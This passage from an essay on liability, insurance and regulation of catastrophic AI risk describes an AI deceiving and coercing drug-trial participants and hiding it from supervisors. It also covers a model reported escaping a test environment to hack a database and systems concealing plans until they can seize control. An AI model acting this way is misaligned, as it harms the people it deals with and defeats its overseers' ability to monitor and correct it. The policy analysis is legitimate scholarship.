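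Traders could reverse the bet. A sceptic gives a pessimist $100 now, and the pessimist repays more than that in ten years if the world still exists. Ignoring ordinary interest, the fair repayment is about $111 if the risk is 10%, $100.10 if it is 0.1%, and $100.01 if it is 0.01%. The last two differ by only nine cents, although the company's bill would be ten times higher at 0.1% than at 0.01%. The sceptic would want much more than nine cents to cover the chance that the pessimist goes bankrupt. The company would also be tempted to manipulate trading, since lowering the market's estimate from 0.1% to 0.09% would save it $480 billion.

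Markets would work better for events that leave traders alive to collect, such as a model breaking out of a test environment or an AI accident killing 50 people within five years. Someone would still have to judge what those prices imply about the risk of extinction, which would bring back some of the discretion the market was supposed to remove.

The timing of the charge also matters. *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* objects to taxing AI systems as they operate, because if a dangerous system already exists, it is unclear who would make it pay. Tan would have developers deposit money with an independent custodian before deployment. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would lose the deposit, even if no harm followed. In Tan's model of two rivals, the deposit would have to be twice what each would lose in a catastrophe to remove the incentive to deploy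 too early, and nobody could afford that. A smaller deposit would still discourage haste, but a company that expected to dominate the world might be willing to forfeit it. The scheme is also partly a licensing system, because somebody must issue the certificates.

### Testing and approval instead of a tax

Disagreement about risk weakens a tax even if the regulator's estimate is sound. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) study a developer that sells licences to many households over two periods and is more optimistic than society about the risk. Each licence benefits its buyer but may harm everyone, and the developer suffers only one person's share of the harm. The developer can first release the system to a limited group, and a larger group makes the trial more likely to reveal something about the harm.

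Charging developers in advance deals with overconfidence better than charging them later. Suppose a licence is worth $100 to its buyer, and the regulator expects the sale to cause $200 of harm to others while the developer expects only $50. If the regulator taxes the actual harm afterwards, the developer expects to pay $50 and sells the licence. If the regulator instead charges its own estimate of $200 in advance, the developer doesn't sell.

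Even with the tax, an optimistic developer tends to include too many people in the trial, because it expects good results and so overvalues the trial as a step towards full release. The regulator could correct this by adjusting the tax if it knew what the developer believed. But the adjusted tax would be lower for pessimists, so every developer would claim to be pessimistic. A single rate set without knowing each developer's beliefs can be right only on average.

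Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage policy instead. The regulator first either approves the system for everyone or limits it to a trial of a set size. After seeing the trial's results, it either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. In the model, this policy gives the best outcome whatever the developer believes. A tax that took all the revenue of any developer that departed from the plan would do equally well. The finding is therefore an argument only against taxes that leave the developer a real choice, the kind a classical liberal would prefer.

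The model also takes society's beliefs as the standard and assumes the regulator has no interests of its own. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that dominant firms may capture regulators and that compliance costs may hold back innovation, but their proof accounts for neither. Coase's warning that administrations are fallible applies to this policy as much as to a tax.

For catastrophes, the trial itself is the more serious problem. The model assumes that harm grows with the number of users and that withdrawing the system ends the harm. These assumptions fit fraud or political polarisation fairly well, because a thousand users can do only limited damage. But one user may be enough to start an epidemic, and a system that escapes during the trial cannot be withdrawn. Experts need to test such systems on isolated computers before any customer has access. Guerreiro and colleagues treat expert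 tests and customer trials as the same thing, though only customer trials expose the public directly.

Deciding whether to approve a project requires a less precise risk estimate than setting a tax on it. A regulator who cannot tell a 0.1% risk of extinction from a 1% risk cannot set the right tax, but can still refuse the $20 billion project because both risks are far above its break-even risk of 1 in 240,000. For most models, though, the estimates would be much lower, and a regulator who cannot tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million would not know whether to approve them.

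## Suing developers: strict liability and punitive damages

Setting a charge in advance requires estimating a danger before it has hurt anybody. Tort law, which lets people sue for injuries other than breaches of contract, applies only once there is a victim, as classical liberals usually prefer. They also like that damages go to the person harmed instead of the treasury, and that no agency has to approve a product or know which precaution is best. Because the same general rules bind a driver, a blasting company and an AI developer, an industry has less to gain by lobbying for rules of its own. Hayek admired the common law, which judges develop case by case, because its general rules forbid certain conduct toward others and otherwise leave people to pursue their own aims.

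Classical liberals disagree about whether someone who took care should still pay for the harm he caused. Richard Epstein argued in *A Theory of Strict Liability* (1973) that he should. Suppose it would cost a man $150 to avoid doing $100 of damage to a stranger's dock. If he owned the dock, he would skip the precaution and bear the $100 loss. Epstein thought he should also bear the loss when someone else owns the dock. The economist Mario Rizzo preferred strict liability on the more Hayekian ground that courts do not know enough to work out which precautions were worth their cost. Rothbard also favoured it, though he demanded much stricter proof of causation than courts do.

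Posner defended negligence, under which the man with the $150 precaution owes nothing. He relied on Judge Learned Hand's test, under which a person is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. A developer that skipped the $5 billion safeguard, which would save outsiders an expected $50 billion, would therefore be negligent. If the safeguard cost $60 billion, the developer could skip it and leave the loss with the victims. Epstein would rather let contracts decide who bears the risk between buyers and sellers, but no contract covers someone who catches a virus that a stranger designed with an AI system.

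### What a victim can claim now

According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026), negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. A plaintiff must show that the developer owed a duty of care and caused the injury by breaching it. The duty applies to securing a model and using it inside the company, as well as to selling it to the public. But it rarely covers purely financial or emotional harm. If a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer may have no claim against the developer.

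Courts also define carelessness narrowly. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the example of a driver who runs somebody over in an SUV. The court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a heavy car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers the same way. A company that ran all the standard tests would probably not be liable, even if no known precaution was good enough and the sensible decision was to wait. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that the industry's voluntary standards already have some legal force, because courts compare a company's conduct with reasonable practice.

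In AXRP's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil explains that product liability is strict only for manufacturing defects, such as one bad unit off an assembly line. AI models rarely have such defects, since the copies are identical. For a defective design, the plaintiff usually has to show that a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury, which is close to proving negligence. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. Product liability also requires a commercial sale or distribution, so it would not cover an accident inside a laboratory. Ramakrishnan describes one from July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database.

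The third route is strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Weil thinks courts could add training and deploying advanced AI to the list. Ramakrishnan sees two obstacles. Courts usually apply the rule to people who use a dangerous thing, not to those who sell it, and an influential restatement of American tort law excludes activities in common use. As more companies build dangerous models, the activity becomes harder to call uncommon, which would exempt developers from strict liability even as the danger spreads.

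Whichever rule applies, the victim has to trace the harm to its source. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI. If she does learn it, she may still have to work out what part the developer, another company that modified the model, and the thief each played.

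The first lawsuits mostly concern the deaths of individual users and their relatives. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her teenage son's suicide. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four related ones. The family of Adam Raine, another teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that its chatbot encouraged him and that the company rushed the model's release despite objections from its own safety researchers. A suit from December 2025 alleges that a chatbot reinforced the delusions of a man who then killed his mother. The plaintiffs in these cases know which chatbot was involved and have the conversations. Victims of an engineered epidemic would have far less evidence. Settlements also compensate families without a court ruling on what the law requires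 of other developers.

### Making a small accident pay for a large risk

Compensation after the event, like Nozick's second rule, fails for human extinction and for any disaster that costs more than the developer can pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes making developers pay before such a disaster happens. Developers would be strictly liable for the harm their systems do. If an accident showed that a developer had also risked an uninsurable catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, which raises separate problems.

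Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. A system willing to do this might instead have waited for a chance to do something much worse. If the jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss is $2 billion, and each of the hundred would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

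In a simpler case, a model has a 10% chance of causing an accident that does $50 million of damage. It also has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $100 million. The developer will pay for the catastrophic risk only if the accident happens, one time in ten, so the punitive damages must be ten times that expected loss, or $1 billion. The developer's expected punitive payment is then $100 million, which is meant to give it a reason to spend up to that amount to remove the risk.

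Weil's general formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives each plaintiff's punitive award:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected uninsurable loss, CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected. The last two terms, EP and EA, are elasticities. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they would cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all compensable harms. The formula thus assigns most of the punitive damages to accidents that resemble the feared catastrophe.

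In the simpler case, N is $100 million. The victims' compensation totals $50 million, and the compensable harm expected beforehand was 10% of that, or $5 million. There is only one kind of accident, so the elasticities cancel out. The award is $100 million × (50 ÷ 5) = $1 billion, which is the correct amount. But the same post later treats CT as the harm the system *actually* did, which is $50 million. That reduces the award to $100 million and the developer's expected payment to $10 million, a tenth of the danger it created. The drug-trial figures have the same flaw unless the accident was certain to happen. If its chance was 10%, the participants should have received $20 billion in total, not $2 billion.

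American courts are unlikely to make such awards under current law. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and Weil concedes that a developer who sincerely believed its system was safe would rarely meet that standard. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the drug trial is 200 times the compensation. In 2007 the court added that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, which would exclude nearly everyone threatened by a catastrophe. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt the plan. He was still presenting it in February 2026, in a talk at Harvard Law School.

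A libertarian might also ask why a trial participant should collect $20 million for a danger that threatened everybody. If exposure to the risk wronged people, all of them have a claim, as under Nozick's third rule; otherwise the company owes only for the injuries it caused. Weil would also put part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund, which looks more like a tax than redress. The plan is easiest to defend as deterrence, so it will appeal more to consequentialist classical liberals than to those who want courts only to remedy wrongs by one person against another.

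### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson had proposed a simpler scheme in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very fast and escapes human control. Hanson is less worried about this than many people but wanted a policy that would help a great deal if the danger was high and cost little if it was low. He reasoned that for every such disaster there should be many near misses, in which a system tries to hide its plans or resist its owners and fails. Developers would be strictly liable for these and would pay

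D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the victims' harm, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose. N (not the same as Weil's N) counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. The system was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide scope of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had negligent monitors, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole property. If M is $1 million, H is $10 million and F is 3, an accident that meets none of the conditions costs $11 million. One that meets four costs $891 million, and one that meets all eight costs about $72 billion.

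Hanson told Weil that he wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, and a rule that everybody knows in advance should appeal to a classical liberal. Weil replies that the formula looks arbitrary, weights every condition equally, and treats conditions as yes-or-no when they are often matters of degree. The list of conditions is also dated, because many ordinary AI products now act as agents across a wide range of tasks. With F at 3, a mundane accident to which both features contributed would lead to nine times the damages of the same accident without them. Lawmakers could drop those two conditions, but they would have to keep revising the list. Hanson later added that the victims should not receive much more than their ordinary damages, and that the rest should go to a much larger group. That division better fits the idea that everyone was at risk.

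### When no accident comes first

Both schemes depend on small accidents being much more common than catastrophes. Suppose a developer can pay at most $10 billion for one accident. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 of these warning accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for a catastrophe of up to $10 trillion. If there are only ten, the limit is $100 billion. Extinction would exceed either limit. At the value the US government places on a life, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of $114 billion. If the chance of a warning accident is 10%, the award would have to be more than $1 trillion.

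Weil argues in the AXRP interview that accidents need not happen for liability to deter developers, as long as developers expect them. A system might reveal that it is dangerous because it pursues only the task at hand, or because it tries to seize control too early. The July 2026 escape suggests that such near misses do occur. But the systems people fear most are capable enough to hide until they can succeed, so they would produce the fewest lawsuits. Misuse may also give little warning, because terrorists who try and fail to make a pathogen will not usually tell anyone which model they used.

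Developers could also prevent the smaller accidents that serve as warnings without reducing the risk of catastrophe. A company might train its model never to deceive trial participants without making it any less likely to seize power. Weil admitted in a discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that liability might encourage this, and wants courts to put heavy weight on the elasticities. How well the formula discourages it depends on which meaning of CT a court adopts. Suppose the company in the simpler case cuts the chance of the $50 million accident from 10% to 1% but leaves the catastrophe as likely as before. If CT is the harm expected beforehand, the award rises to $10 billion and the expected payment stays at $100 million, so the company saves nothing in punitive damages. If CT is the harm actually done, the award stays at $100 million and the expected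 payment falls from $10 million to $1 million, which rewards the company for hiding the problem. Even the first meaning fails to discourage this if the company eliminates the accidents altogether or the award grows too large to collect.

### Juries and tiny probabilities

A jury under Weil's plan would have to decide what chance of catastrophe a reasonable developer should have foreseen at deployment, perhaps one in a million or one in 100,000. For a risk of extinction, the second figure would make the award ten times as large. Weil argues that juries needn't be precise, since developers will respond to the average award they expect, and random errors cancel out. Regulators also have to estimate the risk, and they must do so before any system has failed.

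Juries' errors do not cancel out if a company can go bankrupt. Suppose the correct award is $400 billion, and half of juries would award $100 billion and half $700 billion, so that they are right on average. A company worth $500 billion can pay only $500 billion of the larger award, so its expected payment is $300 billion. Hindsight, by contrast, tends to raise awards, because jurors who have just heard how a system coerced sick people may find it hard to believe that disaster ever looked improbable.

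Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser on AI, objects to giving courts this role. In his view, judges and juries without technical training would be second-guessing engineers' design decisions, and developers would learn the rules one verdict at a time. This objection is strong against negligence, under which the court has to decide what a careful developer would have done. Under strict liability, the court only has to decide whether the system caused the harm, which is why Weil considers strict liability easier to administer. But to set punitive damages, the court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and that requires examining the design to judge how the system was likely to fail. Someone persuaded by Ball could therefore accept strict liability for ordinary damages and reject the rest of Weil's plan.

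### Crimes committed with a model

Strict liability for developers is hardest to justify when someone else uses the model to commit a crime. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming well enough for a novice to break into a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. Hardly anyone thinks the developer should pay merely because its model taught him, but a general rule of strict liability would require that. Developers would respond by withholding useful answers. If a company is liable whenever someone harms himself with information about safe doses of a medicine, it will stop its model from discussing doses, even with the many people who need to know.

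Weil argues that governments should directly subsidise lost benefits of this kind. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't help, because the developer would still gain by blocking each risky answer. The subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, and no government could run such a scheme. Limiting strict liability to exceptionally dangerous abilities avoids the programming case, but then courts must decide whether finding flaws in software is dangerous enough to count, when defenders need to find them too.

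Under negligence, a court can ask whether the crime was foreseeable and whether the developer had reasonable safeguards. States may well differ, as they have over suits against gun makers for mass shootings. Weil argues that AI differs from guns because developers can build safeguards that block many harmful uses and leave the good ones, while nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder.

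The libertarian arguments about later wrong decisions suggest treating a system's own actions differently from misuse. A developer could be strictly liable for what its system does on its own, because no criminal's decision comes between the developer and the harm, and liable for misuse only if it was careless. Ramakrishnan reaches a similar result without strict liability. If a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, the jury could infer carelessness from that alone, and the victim would not need to identify the engineering mistake. The developer could still defend itself by showing that it had taken care. Epstein's argument about the dock owner counts against allowing that defence, because the victim's loss is the same whether or not the developer took care.

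### Courts or regulators first

Weil wants AI policy to rely mainly on liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues give liability a supporting role, and would choose regulation if they could have only one. They point out that it is hard to prove causation and collect very large awards, and that lawsuits take years while AI models change within months. They also worry that the companies most eager to release a dangerous model will be those that most underestimate its danger, and damages deter such companies as poorly as a tax on actual harm does.

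Weil replies that legislatures could announce the liability rules in advance, and that an insurer could supply the caution an overconfident developer lacks. The more important disagreement is about knowledge. Regulators can require precautions that experts already understand, but nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable system reliably safe. Having to pay for every accident gives a company a reason to keep looking for better methods, rather than stopping once it meets a standard. Hayek's followers would make this argument, which is persuasive for dangers that produce lawsuits but much less so for a first accident that kills millions.

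Liability can also discourage companies from looking for danger. A developer that tests whether its model can help make a pathogen, and finds that it can, has created evidence that a future plaintiff could use. Weil's plan makes this problem worse, because a jury would also use the test results to set punitive damages. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues suggested that strict liability might help, since a plaintiff would no longer need the company's records to prove carelessness. By 2026 Ramakrishnan had concluded that no change in liability rules could fully solve the problem, and that government or independent experts must be able to check what developers investigate. A classical liberal who would rather rely on courts therefore has a reason to accept at least a duty to test dangerous models and keep the results, even though that duty applies before any harm. Mack's right to reassurance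 already gives some support to such a duty, and without the results a court would have little evidence of how much risk the developer had taken.

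## Damage no company can pay for: limited liability and compulsory insurance

A court can order a company to pay for a catastrophe, but the victims can collect only what the company has. In Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, Dean Ball imagines a criminal using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Ball puts Anthropic's value at $800 billion, so even if the victims took the whole company, they would recover 16 cents on the dollar.

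Suppose a precaution would cut the probability of that attack by 0.1 percentage points. On Ball's figures, it would save the public an expected $5 billion but save Anthropic's shareholders at most $0.8 billion. If it cost $2 billion, a company that cared only about profit would skip it, even if the courts never made a mistake.

Lawyers call a person or company that cannot pay in full for the harm it causes *judgment-proof*. The economist Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible judgment of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Such people take too little care and engage in activities they would avoid if they had to bear the full loss. For example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear power station that could cause billions of dollars in damage.

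The problem is worse under strict liability, which many libertarians prefer, than under negligence. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would cut the chance of Ball's attack from 0.2% to 0.1%. Under strict liability, the safeguard lowers the company's expected loss from $1.6 billion to $0.8 billion, so it saves less than it costs. Under negligence, a company that installs the safeguard owes nothing, so it saves the full $1.6 billion. But negligence works better only if the court knows which safeguard to require, and for AI it often won't.

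*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors in choosing between liability and rules that apply before any harm: who knows more about the danger, whether the company could pay for the damage, whether victims are likely to sue, and administrative costs. Developers usually know more than officials, which favours liability. But no developer could pay for the worst disasters, and victims might never trace an epidemic to a model, so the case for rules is stronger there. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using both is generally best. Under rules alone, a company that complies pays nothing for any harm it still causes, so it may take on too many risky projects.

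### Is limited liability a privilege?

Part of the shortfall in Ball's example comes from a legal rule called *limited liability*. When a company owes more than it owns, its shareholders lose their shares, but the victims cannot take the shareholders' houses or savings. Without this rule, somebody with $10,000 of Anthropic stock would lose the stock and owe another $52,500.

People who deal with a company by choice can agree to limit its liability without any favour from the state. A bank, for example, can accept the limit and charge the company more interest. The victims of a cyberattack have made no such agreement. Nozick therefore holds that in a minimal state a corporation could limit by contract what it owed its customers, creditors and workers, but its liability to everyone else would be unlimited. He presumes that it would choose to insure against that liability. Rothbard also called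 limited liability for torts an illegitimate privilege, although he thought tort liability was a small part of what corporations owe.

The historian Robert Hessen defended limited liability towards outsiders in *In Defense of the Corporation* (1979). He argued that people ordinarily answer for the wrongs they commit, and that a shareholder who takes no part in running a company has committed none. On this view, unlimited liability is the rule that needs special justification, because it would make a retired teacher who owns shares pay for the decisions of engineers she has never met. The argument is a good defence of passive shareholders like her, but it is much weaker for founders who own a large part of the company and decide which risks it takes. Hessen would hold shareholders responsible if they manage the business.

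If Nozick is right, compulsory insurance corrects an intervention that the state has already made. The state could even let companies choose between buying cover and giving up limited liability. But this argument justifies requiring cover only up to the amount that shareholders could have paid in damages without limited liability. Many of Anthropic's shareholders could not pay $52,500 for every $10,000 they had invested, so some damage would go unpaid even if the state had never limited their liability. Requiring more cover needs a different justification, as does requiring any cover if Hessen is right. The obvious one is that nobody may impose a risk he cannot pay for, but Nozick was unwilling to adopt that as a general rule.

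### How compulsory insurance would work

Companies that could not pay for all the harm they might cause have little reason to insure voluntarily. In Shavell's example, if a person with $30,000 in assets buys $100,000 of liability cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses he would never have borne.

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a scheme modelled on the one for nuclear power. Developers of frontier models would have to insure against "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define these by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the weapon involved or the infrastructure affected. Developers would be strictly liable for them, up to a limit. Their liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer, even if a bank, for example, had also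 used the model badly.

Exclusive liability saves insurers from covering the same accident several times under different companies' policies. But a libertarian could object that it excuses the careless bank, since Nozick denied that one person's responsibility reduces another's.

The premium is supposed to give the developer a reason to be careful. Suppose an insurer sells $10 billion of cover and thinks the chance of a full payout is 1% a year. It needs at least $100 million a year to cover expected claims. If better security halves the chance, the premium can fall by about $50 million, which the developer saves every year. The insurer can also inspect the company or refuse to cover it.

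All this depends on what the insurer can observe. Shavell points out that an insurer can check whether a power station has installed a safety device much more easily than whether its operators are well trained. If the insurer cannot observe how careful a firm is, compulsory cover may make the firm less careful. A utility with $200 million of its own and a $1 billion policy no longer risks losing the $200 million, so it might cut back on inspections. An AI insurer could probably check who has access to a model's weights, but would find it much harder to judge whether the engineers had looked hard enough for signs that the model was deceiving them.

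### Nuclear power and the subsidy charge

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up the US nuclear insurance scheme. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that owners must carry $500 million of private liability insurance for each reactor site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors contribute, regardless of whose reactor failed. The American Nuclear Society puts the total cover at about $16.1 billion per accident.

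Victims might wait a long time for the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), owners pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, or about $2.3 billion a year from 95 reactors. At that rate, collecting everything above the first $500 million would take between six and seven years. Congress would have to address damage beyond the limit, and the act does not specify where the money would come from. The scheme has never been tested by a catastrophe, since no accident has yet used up the private insurance. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to the most claims, and the Congressional Research Service puts the payments at about $71 million in current dollars.

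Its effect on safety is more encouraging. American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the private cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts premiums based on what its inspectors find. The owners also run their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Trout recounts that the institute once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by showing the board warnings that had been ignored.

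Critics say the limit on liability subsidises nuclear power. If an accident did $100 billion of damage, victims or taxpayers would bear about $84 billion of it, and owners pay no premium for that part. The relief is worth $840,000 a year to a plant's owner if the annual chance of such an accident is 1 in 100,000, and $84 million if it is 1 in 1,000. The regulator itself credits the limit with encouraging private investment.

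Trout replies that bankruptcy limits liability anyway. If the legal limit is well above what a company owns and the company must carry insurance, victims get more than they would in an ordinary lawsuit. That answer works well for a utility worth $5 billion. For AI, Trout suggests that a limit much above $200 billion would probably reduce the amount of AI development without making developers more careful. But Ball's figure for Anthropic is $800 billion, so a $200 billion limit would protect up to $600 billion that victims could otherwise claim. A classical liberal who supported compulsory insurance to correct for limited liability would then be accepting a second legal limit on what victims can recover.

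### What insurers will cover

Ordinary business insurance policies probably cover many small losses from AI, because few mention AI and courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that insurers were writing more AI exclusions by late 2025. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. Catastrophes were already largely uninsured, because policies almost always exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

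Insurers told Trout that they might sell a developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6% to 10% of the policy limit, whereas typical cyber insurance costs at most 0.5%. A $300 million catastrophe policy would therefore cost $18 million to $30 million. Trout expects that no insurer would sell cover much above $500 million. Even in established industries, no company seems to have more than $20 billion of cover in total.

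Alphabet or Microsoft could pay a $20 billion judgment without insurance. Trout therefore concludes that inability to pay is not the main problem insurance could solve, though it matters for smaller developers. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and puts more weight on the race for customers, founders' overconfidence, and the fact that safety research helps rivals as much as the company that pays for it. An insurer could charge overconfident founders now for dangers they dismiss, and could fund research for the whole industry.

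Ball and Trout reach different conclusions because they consider different disasters. A $20 billion policy would do almost nothing to prevent the attack Ball describes, because lowering the attack's probability by 0.1 percentage points would reduce expected claims by only $20 million. The combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers, about $1.1 trillion, would cover less than a quarter of the damage. Private insurance thus works best for losses that the largest developers could mostly pay themselves.

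Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, thinks a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve little. If many firms had to buy $100 million policies that allowed exclusions, insurers would exclude catastrophes, and the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries. Trout would instead require only the few leading developers to buy cover, of perhaps $2 billion or more, from financially strong outside insurers, who could not exclude certain named catastrophes. Since nobody sells such policies now, the government would encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make existing insurers provide joint cover if the developers did not.

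This goes well beyond correcting a privilege. Forcing insurers to sell policies is a new intervention against companies that have endangered nobody, and requiring developers to buy cover that nobody sells amounts to a ban. A mutual would avoid forcing insurers to sell, but Trout expects it to have a monopoly. The leading developers would then own the firm that sets their new competitors' premiums, and would face the temptation Mack saw in Nozick's protection firm.

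Pricing is also a problem. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose criticism Trout discusses, expect premiums to depend on crude facts such as a company's size and industry, so a careful developer would pay about as much as a careless one. Trout replies that insurers can still demand particular precautions, and even crude premiums would discourage companies from deploying AI too widely. Insurers' record supports both sides. Trout finds that they coped well with the large cyberattacks of 2017, when claims came to about a third of premiums, but fail badly with dangers they haven't thought of.

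### The government as insurer, and extinction

Where private cover runs out, a government could act as insurer of last resort. It already does this informally, because it cannot credibly commit to refusing help to the victims of a great disaster. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes making developers pay for this guarantee. Anyone training a model above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, based on its estimated danger. In the nuclear scheme, the government instead based indemnity fees on a plant's maximum power, so running a plant more safely did not lower its owner's fee.

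Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk in a regular survey. They would earn more for answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. In theory, each expert then does best by answering honestly, as long as most of the others do. To remove a developer's incentive to lie, officials could ignore its own answers when setting its fee. The survey can reveal what experts believe even if those beliefs are inaccurate, and earlier surveys show that they differ widely.

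The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching formula that favors projects with many backers, so most of the public money would go to research that several rival developers find useful. Under the usual version, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives the whole $4 million, the government adds nothing.

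Neither an insurer nor a government can pay out after extinction. The fee could still discourage a dangerous project, but only as an upfront charge, like Soares's payments, and Trout accepts that it amounts to a Pigouvian tax. Private insurance would not discourage the project, because cover that never pays out would cost almost nothing.

Trout hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes will also make extinction less likely. They might, if the same failures cause both. Better security, for instance, makes a model harder to steal, whether it could kill thousands of people or everyone. But an insurer has no financial reason to look for a danger that would kill everyone without first causing a loss the insurer had to cover.

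## The free-market case against regulating frontier AI

Charges, damages and compulsory insurance all depend on officials or courts judging risks competently and using their power only for safety. Free-market critics of AI regulation doubt that governments can do either. Most of these critics write for American think tanks and magazines, and they accept more regulation than their headlines suggest.

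### McGinnis and what has happened since

The law professor John McGinnis made an early case against regulation in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), a few months before ChatGPT appeared. McGinnis argued that regulators could not tell which lines of research threaten humanity, partly because the danger was neither imminent nor probable, so rules would hold back useful AI. A democracy that regulated alone might give rogue countries an advantage, and a treaty would hardly help because nobody could reliably check on foreign laboratories. McGinnis preferred subsidies for AI that poses no existential threat, so that researchers would learn more about the dangers.

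An official who cannot recognise dangerous research will also struggle to recognise safe research that deserves a subsidy. Still, a mistaken subsidy does less harm than a mistaken ban, because it wastes money without stopping anyone's work.

Events in 2026 have weakened the claim that the danger is not imminent. In April, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls its cyber abilities unprecedented. Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing national-security risks from AI then changed their position. According to Koonin, an executive order in June set up voluntary tests of frontier models and expressly ruled out treating them as compulsory licensing. Within weeks, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, Claude Fable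 5. Anthropic found the restriction so hard to apply that it suspended both models for everyone. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the supposedly voluntary testing programme as licensing in practice.

### What the critics reject and accept

The libertarian Cato Institute responded by asking Congress for clear rules that apply only to significant risks. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) argues that this informal regime may be worse than an approval agency like the one for drugs, which Cato also opposes, because an agency has to decide on technical grounds and give public reasons that companies can challenge. By contrast, the government justified the export controls with verbal evidence, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get them lifted. Cato also largely welcomes a draft federal bill that would make large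 developers publish safety plans, require independent auditors to check them, and give a government testing centre $100 million a year, but it worries that large companies could capture the licensing of the auditors.

The R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, takes a similar position. Its best-known writer on technology, Adam Thierer, favours "permissionless innovation". R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises this as letting experiments go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws to deal with specific abuses. But in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer (2025) told Congress that federal standards bodies should oversee the safety and security of frontier models, and he was open to new transparency requirements and tailored liability rules. But R Street completely rejects government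 ownership of AI companies and the bill described in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). That bill would pause advanced AI development indefinitely, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison.

The libertarian magazine Reason is more hostile to liability. Its article *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026) warns that another Senate bill would impose a "punitive liability regime" on developers. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the free-market, conservative American Enterprise Institute, grants that the risks of powerful AI are real but favors letting practitioners develop safety standards from experience.

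### Principle and practice

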